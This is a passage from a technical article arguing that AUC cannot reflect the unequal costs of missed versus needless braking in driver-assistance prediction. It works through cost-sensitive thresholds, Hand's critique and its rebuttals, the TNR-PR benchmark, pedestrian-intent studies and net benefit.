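Better data could narrow the range. Researchers cannot tell from complaints how often needless braking leads to a crash, because nobody knows how many harmless cases went unreported. But cars can record these cases, and Hyundai used data transmitted by its vehicles when it investigated the unexpected braking. If manufacturers published counts of all such activations, researchers could measure the chance of a rear-end crash instead of guessing it.

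## Why can AUC not register that inequality?

AUC depends only on how a model ranks the cases, and that ranking is the same whether a miss is 4 times as bad as a false alarm or 13,000 times as bad. AUC would also stay the same if misses became false alarms and false alarms became misses, which takes only a few lines to prove.

### Swapping the two errors

Suppose we rename the classes, so that a driver who waits is now a positive and a driver who goes is a negative. We also put a minus sign in front of every score, so that a high score now means the driver will probably wait. Every miss under the old names becomes a false alarm under the new ones, and every false alarm becomes a miss. The new AUC is the chance that a random waiting driver outscores a random driver who goes, with ties counted as half:

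P(−S₀ > −S₁) + ½ P(−S₀ = −S₁) = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀).

The right-hand side is the original AUC, so swapping misses and false alarms leaves it unchanged. If AUC penalised misses more heavily than false alarms, the swap would change its value.

Reading Model P's list, 1111000001, backwards and exchanging the ones and zeros gives the mirrored list, 0111110000. We can treat this as the list of another model that scores drivers in the usual way. The lowest score in Model P's list belongs to a driver who went, while the highest score in the mirrored list belongs to a driver who waited. Both lists have an AUC of 0.80, but a car that has to catch all five drivers who go would brake needlessly for one driver with the mirrored list and for five with Model P's.

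A pair is in the wrong order when the driver who waited outscores the driver who went. The threshold determines which error the car then makes. If the threshold is above both scores, the car misses the driver who went. If it is below both, the car brakes needlessly for the driver who waited. If it lies between them, the car makes both errors. AUC counts one wrong pair in all three cases, so it does not record which error the car makes.

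### What a threshold costs

Costs enter once somebody has chosen a threshold. The expected cost is the average cost per case:

expected cost = (cost of a miss × share of positives × miss rate) + (cost of a false alarm × share of negatives × false positive rate).

The miss rate is one minus the true positive rate. Correct decisions have a cost of zero, a false alarm has a cost of one, and a miss has a cost equal to the cost ratio. The table applies these definitions to the 100 gaps introduced at the beginning, 20 of which the other driver took.

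| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Expected cost, ratio 1 | Ratio 20 | Ratio 190 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 0.12 | 2.02 | 19.02 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 24 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 2.14 |
| Below every score | 0 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

All four rows describe the same model, which has an AUC of about 0.91. At a ratio of 20, the worst of these thresholds has more than four times the expected loss of the best. At a ratio of 190, the value in the previous section's main example, slowing for everybody would be better than using any of the other three thresholds.

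If the scores are calibrated, we can work out the best threshold without a table. Suppose the other driver will go with probability p. Keeping speed costs p × cost ratio on average, and slowing costs 1 − p. Slowing is cheaper when p × cost ratio is greater than 1 − p, which means when

p > 1 / (1 + cost ratio).

With equal costs, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 1/21, or about 4.8%, at a ratio of 20, and to about 0.5% at 190. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general rule and stresses that it can be right to act as if something will happen when it probably won't. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

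The rule also works backwards, because any threshold t on a calibrated score implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a needless brake. *MTF-Net* counts any score above 0.5 as a crossing, which amounts to treating both errors as equally bad. A threshold of 0.8 would be right only if a needless brake were four times as bad as a miss.

Elkan adds that some models rank cases well but give probabilities that are too extreme, and that for these it is better to find the threshold by trying different values on real data than to calculate it. Elkan also warns that all costs must be measured from the same baseline. A well-known German credit data set breaks this rule by assigning a cost of 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid and 0 to refusing one who would have defaulted, although the bank's cash flow after a refusal is the same in both cases.

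The same slip is easy to make in driving, since slowing takes time even when the other driver does turn. If slowing always carries a loss of 1 and failing to slow for a turning driver carries a loss of 20, the car should slow when 20p is greater than 1, so the threshold is 5% instead of 4.8%. If the larger loss is 4 instead of 20, the correction is bigger, from 20% to 25%.

### The better model depends on the cost ratio

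The table compares models P and Q. For each ratio, it gives the threshold that minimizes each model's total loss over the ten gaps, and the resulting loss in units of one false alarm.

| Cost ratio | Model P slows for | Cost of P | Model Q slows for | Cost of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | top 4 | 1 | top 7 | 2 |
| 2 | top 4 | 2 | top 7 | 2 |
| 5 | top 4 or all 10 | 5 | top 7 | 2 |
| 20 | all 10 | 5 | top 7 | 2 |

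When a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, Model P is better, as its higher AUC suggests. It misses one driver and never brakes needlessly, while Model Q misses no one but brakes needlessly twice. Above a ratio of 2, Model Q is better, because one miss is then worse than two false alarms. Above 5, the only sensible use of Model P is to slow for everybody, which needs no model. The AUCs are 0.80 for Model P and 0.76 for Model Q in every row.

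The ratio at which the order flips also depends on how common positives are. If we replace each waiting driver with nine identical ones, so that 10% of cases are positive, catching everyone with Model Q takes 18 needless brakes and the order flips at a ratio of 18. At a ratio of 20, Model Q is still better, but only by 18 against 20. At a ratio of 4 or 7, two of the values estimated in the previous section, Model P is better.

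### Can the costs wait until later?

The main defence of AUC is that it was only meant to measure ranking. One team can build the model that ranks cases best, and another team that knows the costs can set the threshold afterwards. This division of work is attractive when nobody knows the exact cost ratio, or when the same model will be used in cars and lorries, which brake differently.

The defence works if one model's ROC curve is at least as high as the other's everywhere. For any threshold on the lower curve, the higher curve then has a point with the same false positive rate and no more misses. The model with the higher curve can therefore achieve an expected cost no greater than the other's at any cost ratio or share of positives. Its AUC is also at least as large, so the model with the larger AUC is at least as good a choice.

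Even then, a higher AUC does not necessarily reduce the cost. Swapping the second and third gaps in Model Q's list gives 1101011000. The curve is nowhere lower than before, and the AUC rises from 0.76 to 0.80. But at any ratio above 2/3, the lowest possible cost is still 2, reached by slowing for the top seven gaps. The revised Model Q has the same AUC as Model P but, at a ratio of 20, less than half the cost.

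When the curves cross, as those of P and Q do, each model is better over part of the range, and which part the car will use depends on the costs. Choosing the model before the costs can therefore leave the second team with the wrong model, which it cannot fix by changing the threshold.

ROC curves probably cross often. Hand argues that researchers tend to compare models of similar quality, often successive versions of one model, whose curves lie close together. As evidence, Hand cites *The Case Against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms* (Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi, 1998), which compared a variety of classifiers on ten public data sets. Only one of the ten data sets had a classifier that dominated all the others.

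If no model beats all its rivals everywhere, some curves must cross, but a particular pair may not. Even if two curves do cross, they may do so where no sensible driver-assistance system would operate, such as where it would miss half of all pedestrians. It is therefore worth plotting the curves to see whether they cross in a range the system would use.

### Hand's charge that each model gets its own ruler

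Crossing curves were already a known problem. In 2009, Hand made the more serious criticism that AUC implicitly weights errors differently for different models.

To simplify the argument, we can combine the costs of misses and false alarms into a single number, c, which is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs. This equals 1/(1 + cost ratio), which is also the best threshold for a calibrated probability. It is 0.5 when the costs are equal and close to 0 when misses are far worse.

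1. Scale the two costs so that they add up to 1. The expected cost at a threshold is then c × share of negatives × false positive rate + (1 − c) × share of positives × miss rate.
2. For each c, use the threshold that makes this cost as low as possible. If the ROC curve is smooth and gets steadily flatter from left to right, this is the score at which a fraction c of cases are positive.
3. Since nobody knows c exactly, average the lowest cost over the plausible values of c, giving more weight to the likelier ones.
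4. Now choose a particular set of weights, under which the best thresholds are distributed exactly like the model's own scores. Drawing a value of c is then the same as drawing a random case and putting the threshold at its score.
5. At that score, a fraction c of the cases are positive and a fraction 1 − c are negative. Multiplying by c therefore picks out the positives among the cases that set the threshold, and multiplying by 1 − c picks out the negatives. Each of the two terms in step 1 becomes share of positives × share of negatives × the chance that a random negative outscores a random positive.

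That chance is 1 − AUC, so the sum is

average lowest cost = 2 × share of positives × share of negatives × (1 − AUC).

Ranking models by AUC therefore amounts to ranking them by an average loss whose weights come from each model's own scores. Hand calls this incoherent, because how much worse a miss is than a false alarm depends on the road and the people on it, not on which software the car runs. It is like measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres and then comparing the numbers.

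Two models of the same road can give different scores and still have the same AUC of 0.80. The earlier model, which uses only gap size, gives scores of 80% and 20%. The other gives 10% to a quarter of the gaps, 50% to half of them and 90% to the remaining quarter. Both models' scores are correct as probabilities.

By Hand's derivation, the AUC of the gap-size model averages misclassification costs over cost ratios of 4 and 1/4. The AUC of the three-score model averages them over ratios of 9, 1 and 1/9, with half of the weight on 1. The two AUCs are equal, but the models' costs differ when we apply the same ratio to both. At a ratio of 1, the cost per gap is 0.20 for the gap-size model and 0.30 for the three-score model. At a ratio of 4, the costs are 0.50 and about 0.38, respectively.

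Hand gives a more extreme example, in which two curves both have an AUC of 0.75 but AUC puts about 70% of the weight on equal costs for one and none for the other. On a small set of bank customers, a model using age, family and phone ownership had an AUC of 0.567 and one using housing and debts had 0.591, but the H-measure, Hand's replacement for AUC, ranked the first model higher. Both models were very weak, so this is better evidence that the measures can disagree than that the disagreement matters in practice.

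### A reply that puts the threshold anywhere

Hand's derivation assumes that the model's user always finds the best threshold for the costs. Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, call this overly optimistic because users may know nothing about ROC curves and the best threshold on one data set may not be the best on another. They also point out that the pair count involves no model-dependent weights, so the incoherence can arise only when people read AUC as a measure of classification cost.

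They then offer a cost reading of their own. Draw c at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Separately, draw a random case and use its score as the threshold, whatever c is. With the two costs scaled to add up to 2, the expected cost is

2 × share of positives × share of negatives × (1 − AUC) + ½ × (share of positives² + share of negatives²).

Averaging over c gives both errors an average cost of 1, so the expected cost is the error rate. This is the probability that the threshold set by one randomly drawn case misclassifies a second. If one case is positive and the other negative, this happens when they are ranked in the wrong order, which has probability 1 − AUC. If both belong to the same class, it happens half the time.

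This procedure depends on the model only through its AUC, so it answers the charge of incoherence. But even a perfect ranking has an expected cost of 0.25 when the classes are equal in size, because the procedure often puts the threshold in the wrong place.

The uniform costs matter very little here, although they look poorly suited to driving. They give half of the weight to situations in which a needless brake is worse than a miss, and less than 5% to those in which a miss is more than 20 times as bad as a needless brake. Over all eleven cuts on the ten gaps, Model P makes 20 misses and 20 false alarms, and Model Q makes 21 of each, so Model P has the lower average cost at every cost ratio. At a ratio of 20, the average cost per cut is about 38 for Model P and 40 for Model Q.

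Those averages are far above the models' costs of 5 and 2 at their best thresholds. When thresholds are random, AUC ranks the models correctly whatever the costs. It ranks them wrongly only when someone chooses the threshold with the costs in mind. An engineer who knows that a miss can kill a pedestrian will certainly consider the costs, even if the chosen threshold is not quite the best one. Flach and colleagues show that AUC can be a consistent measure of cost for a user who ignores the costs when choosing a threshold.

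Baranovski (November 2026) concludes that AUC measures every model the same way when read as a measure of ranking, but not when read as an average over cost thresholds. In one example, a lender can fund three loans and is choosing between two models. The first has an AUC of 0.80, and its top three applicants include two who would repay and one who would default. The second has an AUC of only 0.72, but all of its top three would repay. The first model's AUC is higher because it ranks applicants better further down the list, where the lender makes no decisions.

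The same happens with Model P, whose AUC is one half plus the average of its Youden indices. Slowing for the top five to nine gaps is never the best choice at any cost ratio, because these cuts only add needless braking, but each counts as much in the average as any other cut. At a ratio of 20, the car slows for all ten drivers and the index is zero, so Model P's AUC is above 0.5 only because of cuts that this car would not use.

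Baranovski also notes that the Youden index has a cost ratio built in. It gives the true and false positive rates equal weight, which is right only when

cost of a miss × share of positives = cost of a false alarm × share of negatives.

The implied weight of a missed positive relative to a false one is therefore the number of negatives per positive. It is 1 when half the cases are positive and 39 when 2.5% are, as with secondary crashes on the Florida freeways. An engineer who picks the threshold with the highest Youden index would treat a missed secondary crash as 39 times as bad as a false warning purely because such crashes are rare.

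### Is AUC at fault, or its use?

*The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) examines tools that predict whether someone will reoffend, neglect a child or drop out of school. Agencies typically select a model by AUC and set its thresholds afterwards. The paper argues that this makes a policy decision, how to weigh false positives against false negatives, look like a technical one.

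One of its cases is PATTERN, which the US Department of Justice uses to sort federal prisoners into four risk levels. The levels affect how prisoners can earn credits towards earlier release. The department has moved the thresholds several times, partly to reduce racial disparities. Moving the thresholds changes who gets which opportunities without changing the AUC. The department has acknowledged that AUC is less useful for judging the tool as people use it in practice.

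Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also explain what the area leaves out. At the best threshold, the slope of the ROC curve matches the costs:

slope = (share of negatives / share of positives) / cost ratio.

If 20% of drivers go and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is where the ROC curve's slope is 0.2. Lowering the threshold prevents enough misses to outweigh the extra false alarms only to the left of that point. Nobody can recover the curve's slopes from the area under it.

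Baker, Bosch and colleagues replied in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) that most of these faults come from how people use metrics, and would remain if agencies replaced AUC with another metric. They particularly object to the critics treating accuracy as a gold standard despite its well-known faults. They concede that some thresholds matter more than others, and recommend reporting several measures, including the area under only the relevant part of the curve.

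The objection to accuracy is fair, but it does not justify using AUC in the critics' own example. From highest score to lowest, with 1 marking a positive, their two lists are 1110101000, with an AUC of 0.88, and 1011110000, with an AUC of 0.84. With each list at its best threshold, the second is more accurate, by 90% to 80%. It can catch every positive with one false alarm, while the first needs two, and its expected cost is lower whenever a miss costs more than half as much as a false alarm.

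Baker and colleagues have better arguments for looking at more than one threshold. Conditions change after a model goes into use, so a model that works well over a range of thresholds is safer than one tested at a single threshold. Many systems also have several responses with different downsides, as a car does if it eases off the accelerator before braking. These are reasons to average over the thresholds a car might use, but AUC covers a much wider range.

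They also argue that choosing one model from many requires a single number to sort by. Expected cost at the best threshold is such a number. Calculating it requires a cost ratio, but a rough estimate is often enough. To choose between Models P and Q on these ten gaps, an engineer only has to know whether a miss is more than twice as bad as a needless brake.

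## What do driving studies find when they score models by AUC and by other measures?

The benchmark that Schumann and colleagues published in 2023 accounts for the fact that one type of error can be more serious than the other, without estimating how much more serious. It scores early predictions by AUC because the car can still easily correct either error. For predictions just before the critical time, it uses the true negative rate under perfect recall (TNR-PR), which allows no misses.

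### How the benchmark works

The data are the lane changes, roundabout entries and simulated left turns from earlier sections, with the lane changes in a full and a restricted version. Schumann and colleagues tested six models. Two of them, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, are neural networks that predict the other vehicle's path. The other four predict only whether the driver will take the gap:

- Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.
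- A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees.
- A deep belief network is an older type of neural network.
- A "metaheuristic" model combines the other five.

The path models need an extra step to produce a score. Each predicts many equally likely paths for the same driver, and the score is the share that enter the contested space before the car does. If 30 of 100 paths do, the score is 0.3.

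Each model learned from 80% of the cases in a data set and made predictions for the other 20%. The researchers chose the test cases either at random (the random split) or by picking the least intuitive behaviour, such as taking a very small gap or refusing a very large one (the difficult split). In the difficult split, the models therefore had to predict choices unlike those in their training data. The researchers also varied whether the models received two or ten moments of the vehicles' past movement.

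There are four data sets, comprising two versions of the lane-change data, one set of roundabouts and one of left turns. Each is tested for AUC at two early prediction times, with two splits and two input lengths, which gives 32 tests. TNR-PR is tested just before the critical time, when only the roundabout and left-turn data contain any positives, which leaves eight tests.

### Why AUC is only for early predictions

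Schumann and colleagues accept that AUC ignores the severity of errors when a prediction comes well before the critical time, but not at the last useful moment. They therefore proposed TNR-PR for that moment. It takes three steps to calculate:

1. Find the lowest score that the model gave to any driver who took the gap.
2. Put the threshold just below that score, so that the car slows for every driver who goes.
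3. Count the share of waiting drivers who score below the threshold.

That share measures how often the car could avoid needless braking without missing anyone in the test set. For the ten gaps in the running example, it is 0% for Model P, because that model's lowest score belongs to a driver who went, and 60% for Model Q. TNR-PR therefore ranks the two models in the opposite order from AUC.

Early and late predictions are less distinct in some of the data. At the roundabouts, the car was typically 2.5 seconds away when the gap opened and 1.0 second away just before the critical time. The extra 1.5 seconds give the car only a little time to correct a wrong prediction. Ignoring severity is easier to justify for the early lane-change predictions, where the car was typically more than eight seconds away.

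### What the six models achieved

Among the four yes-or-no models, logistic regression had the best AUC in 18 of the 32 tests. It was best in all 16 tests with the random split but in only two of the 16 with the difficult split. A researcher who used only the random split would have concluded that the simplest model was best in every test. Both splits were scored by AUC, so the reversal comes from the choice of test cases, not from AUC.

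More complex models did not reliably do better. AgentFormer has ten times as many adjustable parameters as Trajectron++ and had beaten it on earlier pedestrian benchmarks, but here it consistently did worse. Schumann and colleagues suspect it fitted the details of these fairly small data sets too closely. A yes-or-no model had the best AUC in all 16 lane-change tests, while the path models did about as well as the yes-or-no models on the roundabouts and left turns. The lane-change predictions reach roughly ten seconds ahead, which gives errors in a predicted path more time to build up.

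The left turns show how easily a high AUC can be misread. With ten past moments as input, the models did fairly well on them, but with two they often did worse than on any other data set. The models with ten moments also had to predict later, when the other car might already have started to roll, because the recordings lacked data from before the gap opened.

Logistic regression had the best TNR-PR in five of the eight tests. With the difficult split, however, no model did substantially better than a random predictor on both data sets. In 2023, Schumann and colleagues concluded that no existing model could make automated cars substantially more efficient in every scenario. The two path models they tested dated from 2020 and 2021.

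The difficult split partly explains this result. If a test set contained only small gaps that drivers took and large gaps that they refused, a model that had correctly learned that drivers prefer large gaps would score the refused gaps higher and do worse than guessing by either measure. The result is a serious warning about predicting unusual drivers, but it does not show how often these models would fail in ordinary traffic.

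### How far to trust TNR-PR

A single driver can determine a model's TNR-PR. Without the driver at the bottom of Model P's list in the test set, the model's TNR-PR would have been 100% instead of 0%, while its AUC would have risen only from 0.80 to 1.0. Path models are especially vulnerable to this because a driver who goes gets a score of zero if none of the paths predicted for that driver enters the gap in time. The car must then slow for everyone to avoid a miss, so TNR-PR is zero however well the model ranks the other drivers.

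Late-accepted gaps are also scarce. There are 33 in the roundabout data and 369 in the left-turn data, so a test set with a fifth of the cases has only about seven for roundabouts and about 74 for left turns.

These numbers affect what counts as a good result. Suppose a model gives random scores to m positives and one negative. The negative is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking, and TNR-PR counts it as cleared only if it comes last. A random model therefore clears, on average,

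1 / (m + 1)

of the negatives. This is 12.5% with seven positives but only 1.3% with 74. A TNR-PR of 12% would be no better than guessing on the roundabouts and about nine times better on the left turns. Adding positives to a test set can lower TNR-PR but never raise it, so values from test sets of different sizes are not comparable. AUC has no such tendency to fall as a test set grows.

The same formula shows why perfect recall on a test set does not guarantee it on the road. A new driver who goes, even one from the same population, has a 1 / (m + 1) chance of scoring below all m positives in the test set. If an engineer sets the threshold just low enough to catch all seven late drivers in a test set, the car will miss one in eight such drivers on average. If those seven happen to be unrepresentative, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 35%. To bring the average down to one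 in 1,000, the engineer would need 999 late drivers, about 30 times as many as in the whole roundabout data set.

Schumann and colleagues describe TNR-PR as the likelihood of preventing needless braking "while guaranteeing safe interactions". This guarantee holds only for the drivers in the test set. Setting the threshold on one group of drivers and counting the misses in another would give a more realistic estimate, but recall in the second group would probably not be perfect.

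TNR-PR also treats a miss as infinitely worse than a false alarm. Suppose a model can catch 73 of 74 drivers who go with 15 false alarms, but needs 115 more false alarms to catch the last one. TNR-PR always uses the lower threshold, which catches all 74. This is the right choice if a miss is 190 times as bad as a false alarm, but the wrong one if it is 20 times as bad. The rough estimates of this ratio for errors close to the critical time ranged from 4 to 13,000, so the simplification does little harm in some situations but matters in others.

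Schumann and colleagues recognise some of these limits. They call for data with more late-accepted gaps, which would make late measures more meaningful, and say the field still needs a metric that better reflects a prediction model's purpose in an automated car.

### Three later studies of path and gap prediction

Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), from the same group, used the benchmark in *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic* to test whether psychological theory helps predict what unusual drivers do. They adapted Commotions, a model that simulates how a driver decides. It assumes that drivers perceive other vehicles imprecisely, consider what the other driver is likely to do, and change their behaviour only when enough evidence has built up. They compared it with Trajectron++ and logistic regression on the roundabouts, the left turns and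 simulator recordings from a crossroads. Each data set had ten random splits and one difficult split.

They used AUC at two early moments and TNR-PR at the last useful one, but could not calculate TNR-PR for the crossroads because those data lacked late-accepted gaps. This left eight comparisons with each of the other models. On the random splits, Commotions was significantly better than logistic regression in one comparison and worse in two. On the difficult splits, it was better in six and never worse. Two of the eight comparisons used TNR-PR, so at least four of those six used AUC. The results therefore support using theory mainly for early predictions of unusual behaviour.

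Commotions had no such advantage over Trajectron++. In the eight comparisons on the difficult splits, it was never better and was worse in two. These comparisons were not quite fair, because Trajectron++ received two-dimensional positions while Commotions received only distances along a simplified route.

Commotions, however, had a lower average displacement error than Trajectron++ on the random splits of all three data sets. At the roundabouts, its average error was 1.08 metres, compared with 1.43 for Trajectron++. But Commotions itself predicts whether and when the driver will go, and the benchmark uses versions of Trajectron++ to turn that prediction into a path. The lower error therefore shows that the combination works well, but not that Commotions alone predicts paths better.

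In *Smooth-Trajectron++*, Westerhout, Schumann and Zgonnikov (2023) modified Trajectron++ so that its attention to surrounding vehicles changes more gradually, as human attention is thought to do. They tested five strengths of smoothing on the restricted lane-change data, using AUC and displacement errors. They could not use TNR-PR because the data contained no late-accepted gaps.

When the gap opened, only one of the five versions had a notably higher AUC than the original on the random split, and most had a lower AUC on the difficult split. At the fixed time before arrival, four of the five did better than the original on the difficult split. Westerhout and colleagues found no consistent benefit on these data, and with five versions and several test conditions, a few improvements would be likely by chance. On nuScenes, a collection of city recordings, smoothing did reduce the error in pedestrians'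 predicted positions four seconds ahead, from 0.886 metres to 0.842 at best. That comparison included no measure of yes-or-no predictions.

The group later expanded the benchmark into a platform with 12 data sets, many of them not specific to gap acceptance. In one experiment, reported in *STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025), they tested four newer path models on German roundabouts. They trained each model in three ways: on mostly American traffic, on the roundabouts, or on the American traffic followed by a short period on the roundabouts. They scored the 12 versions on gap acceptance by AUC and by expected calibration error, the average difference between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. They also report a "miss rate", but this refers to predicted paths that end too far from the real one, not to drivers the model failed to flag.

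All 12 AUCs were between 0.966 and 0.990. A model called FJMP had the lowest when it was trained only on American traffic. Even the best of its six predicted paths was 5.8 metres from the real one on average, so a model can rank drivers well even when its predicted paths are inaccurate.

A model can have such a high AUC and still recognize late entries poorly. These made up 5% of the accepted gaps in the 2023 roundabout data. If a model ranked the other 95% perfectly when the gap opened but ranked the late entries at random, its AUC would still be 0.975. With the same mix, an AUC of 0.990 could mean an AUC of only 0.80 on the late entries. The *STEP* experiments did not include TNR-PR or a separate result for late entries, either of which could have revealed such a weakness.

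The calibration errors ranged from 0.259 to 0.500, which would make the probabilities far too inaccurate for a planner to use directly. But six of the 12 values were 0.499 or 0.500, which may come from the way the error is calculated. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* reports two very different calibration errors for one model and data set: 0.36 when calculated from the probability of crossing, and 0.05 when calculated from the probability of whichever outcome the model predicted.

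### Selecting pedestrian models by AUC

*Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (July 2026) describes missed crossings as more serious than false alarms, but uses AUC to decide when to stop training and to rank its model against others. All its other measures use a threshold of 0.5, which suits calibrated scores only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

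On PIE, the Toronto street recordings, the new model has the highest AUC in the comparison, 0.90. TrouSPI-Net, a model from 2021, has 0.88. Their precision and recall imply that for every 100 pedestrians who cross, the new model misses 19 and raises about 15 false alarms, while TrouSPI-Net misses 11 and raises about 33. TrouSPI-Net is therefore better at these thresholds if a miss is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm. The new model might do better than TrouSPI-Net at a lower threshold, but the paper gives no results that would show whether it does.

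Another rival, MTMGN, appears to be better still. It has an AUC of only 0.87, but a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.95, so it seems to make fewer errors of both kinds. A simple check casts doubt on this. Accuracy, precision and recall together determine the share of positives in a test set:

share of positives = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall / precision).

The published figures imply a share of about 23% for the new model and 27% for TrouSPI-Net, but 68% for MTMGN. Rounding cannot explain the difference. The MTMGN figures may come from a different selection of cases, or from counting pedestrians who do not cross as the positives. Either way, we cannot compare MTMGN's recall directly with that of the other models.

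Small differences in AUC also call for caution. On the part of JAAD (another collection of street recordings) that has behaviour labels, the new model's AUC is 0.73 in the abstract, 0.70 in the main comparison and 0.72 in a test of the model's components. These values differ by up to 0.03, while the model's lead over the next-best model in the main comparison is 0.01.

### What an AUC leaves out about pedestrians

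*Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (March 2026) reports precision and recall separately for pedestrians who cross and those who do not, so readers can see which errors increase when AUC falls. The model's AUC is 0.94 on PSI 1.0, a collection of 110 videos, and 0.79 on the larger and more varied PSI 2.0. It misses only slightly more of the crossings on PSI 2.0 (19%, up from 16%), but it wrongly flags 39% of the pedestrians who do not cross, up from 6%. At the chosen thresholds, the more varied videos therefore mainly lead to more needless braking. The two AUCs alone do not show whether the car would brake needlessly more often or hit more people.

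The paper also adjusts the model's probabilities after training by dividing its raw outputs by a constant. On PSI 2.0, this reduces the Brier score from 0.214 to 0.188 but leaves the AUC unchanged, because the cases stay in the same order.

The next table shows which errors readers can work out from five recent studies. The false alarm rates in the first two rows are estimates from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

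| Study | Test data | AUC | Crossings missed | Non-crossing pedestrians flagged | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* | PIE | 0.90 | 19% | about 5% | 0.5 |
| Same model design | JAAD, with behaviour labels | 0.70 | 8% | about two thirds | 0.5 |
| *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* | PSI 1.0 | 0.94 | 16% | 6% | chosen mainly by F1 on validation data |
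| Same model design | PSI 2.0 | 0.79 | 19% | 39% | chosen mainly by F1 on validation data |
| *NightSteps*, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 115 night-time clips | none | 15 of 32 | 31 of 83 | none, yes-or-no answers |
| *NightSteps*, ChatGPT 5.5 | 115 night-time clips | none | 11 of 32 | 13 of 83 | none, yes-or-no answers |
| Vinkestijn and You, existing model TrEP | JAAD, 2 seconds ahead | 0.58 | only indirectly | only indirectly | best F1 on half the test cases |
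| Abdelrahman and colleagues | cameras at two Florida junctions | none | unknown | unknown | not stated |

Recall alone is not enough to judge the model in the second row. The model misses only 8% of crossings, but it also flags about two thirds of the pedestrians who do not cross. Its modest AUC of 0.70 is a better warning of this problem than its high recall of 0.92.

On the night-time clips, ChatGPT missed fewer crossings than Gemini and also raised fewer false alarms, so it did better on this sample however the two kinds of error are weighted. But it missed only four fewer pedestrians, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Since both assistants gave only yes-or-no answers, an engineer could not make either of them more cautious by lowering a threshold.

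Vinkestijn and You report AUC, accuracy and F1 for predictions one to four seconds ahead. Readers can calculate the miss rate from accuracy, F1 and the share of pedestrians who cross, but rounding makes the result imprecise. *MTF-Net* covers the same times and includes precision and recall. *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) reports AUC, precision and recall for predictions one to two seconds ahead.

In the last row of the table, *VRU-CIPI* (Abdelrahman, Abdel-Aty and Tran, 2025) reports a recall of 96.7% for a model that predicts which of two crosswalks a waiting pedestrian or cyclist will use. An error means choosing the wrong crosswalk, not predicting that someone will stay on the pavement, so the recall gives no information about missed crossings, and the remaining 3.3% is not a miss rate.

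These studies also use a different time scale from the gap-acceptance benchmark. In a pedestrian study, a prediction "one to two seconds ahead" is made one to two seconds before the pedestrian starts to cross, not before the car arrives. Some cars in the test data may have been far enough away to brake gently, while others may have been close to their critical time. A miss is much more serious in the second group, but a single AUC or recall for all the cases combines both groups.

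Where studies' miss rates are known, they apply to only one threshold. At a cost ratio of 20, for example, the best threshold for calibrated scores is about 5%. Results at 0.5 don't show how many crossings the model would miss at 5%, or how often the car would brake for people who stay on the pavement. Researchers could report both by tabulating misses and false alarms at several thresholds, using the same scores they already use to calculate AUC.

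## How can unequal error costs be built into a score?

A reader given a table of misses and false alarms at several thresholds must still weigh one error against the other. Several measures build this weighting into the score, but each requires someone to supply information about the costs. Depending on the measure, this is a single cost ratio, a minimum recall, a range of cost ratios, or the rule by which the car will act.

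### One agreed cost ratio

If everyone agrees on the ratio, expected cost is enough. At a ratio of 20, with each model at its best cutoff, it is 0.2 per gap for Model Q and 0.5 for Model P, in units of one false alarm. Medical researchers often report the same information as net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Net benefit counts the correct alarms and subtracts the false ones at an exchange rate:

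net benefit = (share of positives × true positive rate) − (share of negatives × false positive rate) / cost ratio.

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare net benefit to the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars. They set the exchange rate between the two kinds of error from the risk at which a doctor would act. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer would biopsy at a risk of 10% or higher, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

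Model Q catches all five drivers who turn and brakes needlessly for two, so its net benefit at a ratio of 20 is 0.5 − 0.2/20, or 0.49. This is equivalent to catching 49 turning drivers in every 100 gaps with no needless braking. Model P does best by slowing for everyone, which gives 0.5 − 0.5/20, or 0.475. Vickers and colleagues always compare a model with acting on everyone and acting on no one, and Model P adds nothing at this ratio because its best result is the same as acting on everyone.

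The difference of 0.015 between the models looks trivial because it is measured in caught drivers. Multiplying it by the cost ratio converts it to false alarms. Model Q causes 30 fewer needless brakes per 100 gaps, and neither model misses anyone. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, found the same effect when they predicted deaths from heart disease among 4,658 people. At a threshold of 15%, their two models seemed about equally good in one unit and clearly different in the other, although they ranked the same way in both.

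The main weakness of net benefit is that each value holds for only one ratio. A cutoff that suits one ratio can be useless at another. In the heart disease data, the cutoff with the highest Youden index was a risk of about 31%. Rousson and Zumbrunn kept that cutoff and varied the threshold that a doctor or patient would want. As the threshold moved away from the cutoff, net benefit soon fell below that of treating everyone or treating no one.

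### A required recall

Sometimes nobody specifies a ratio, but a regulator or carmaker requires the system to catch a certain share of positives. Engineers can then compare models by their false positive rates at that recall. TNR-PR is the special case in which the required recall is 100%.

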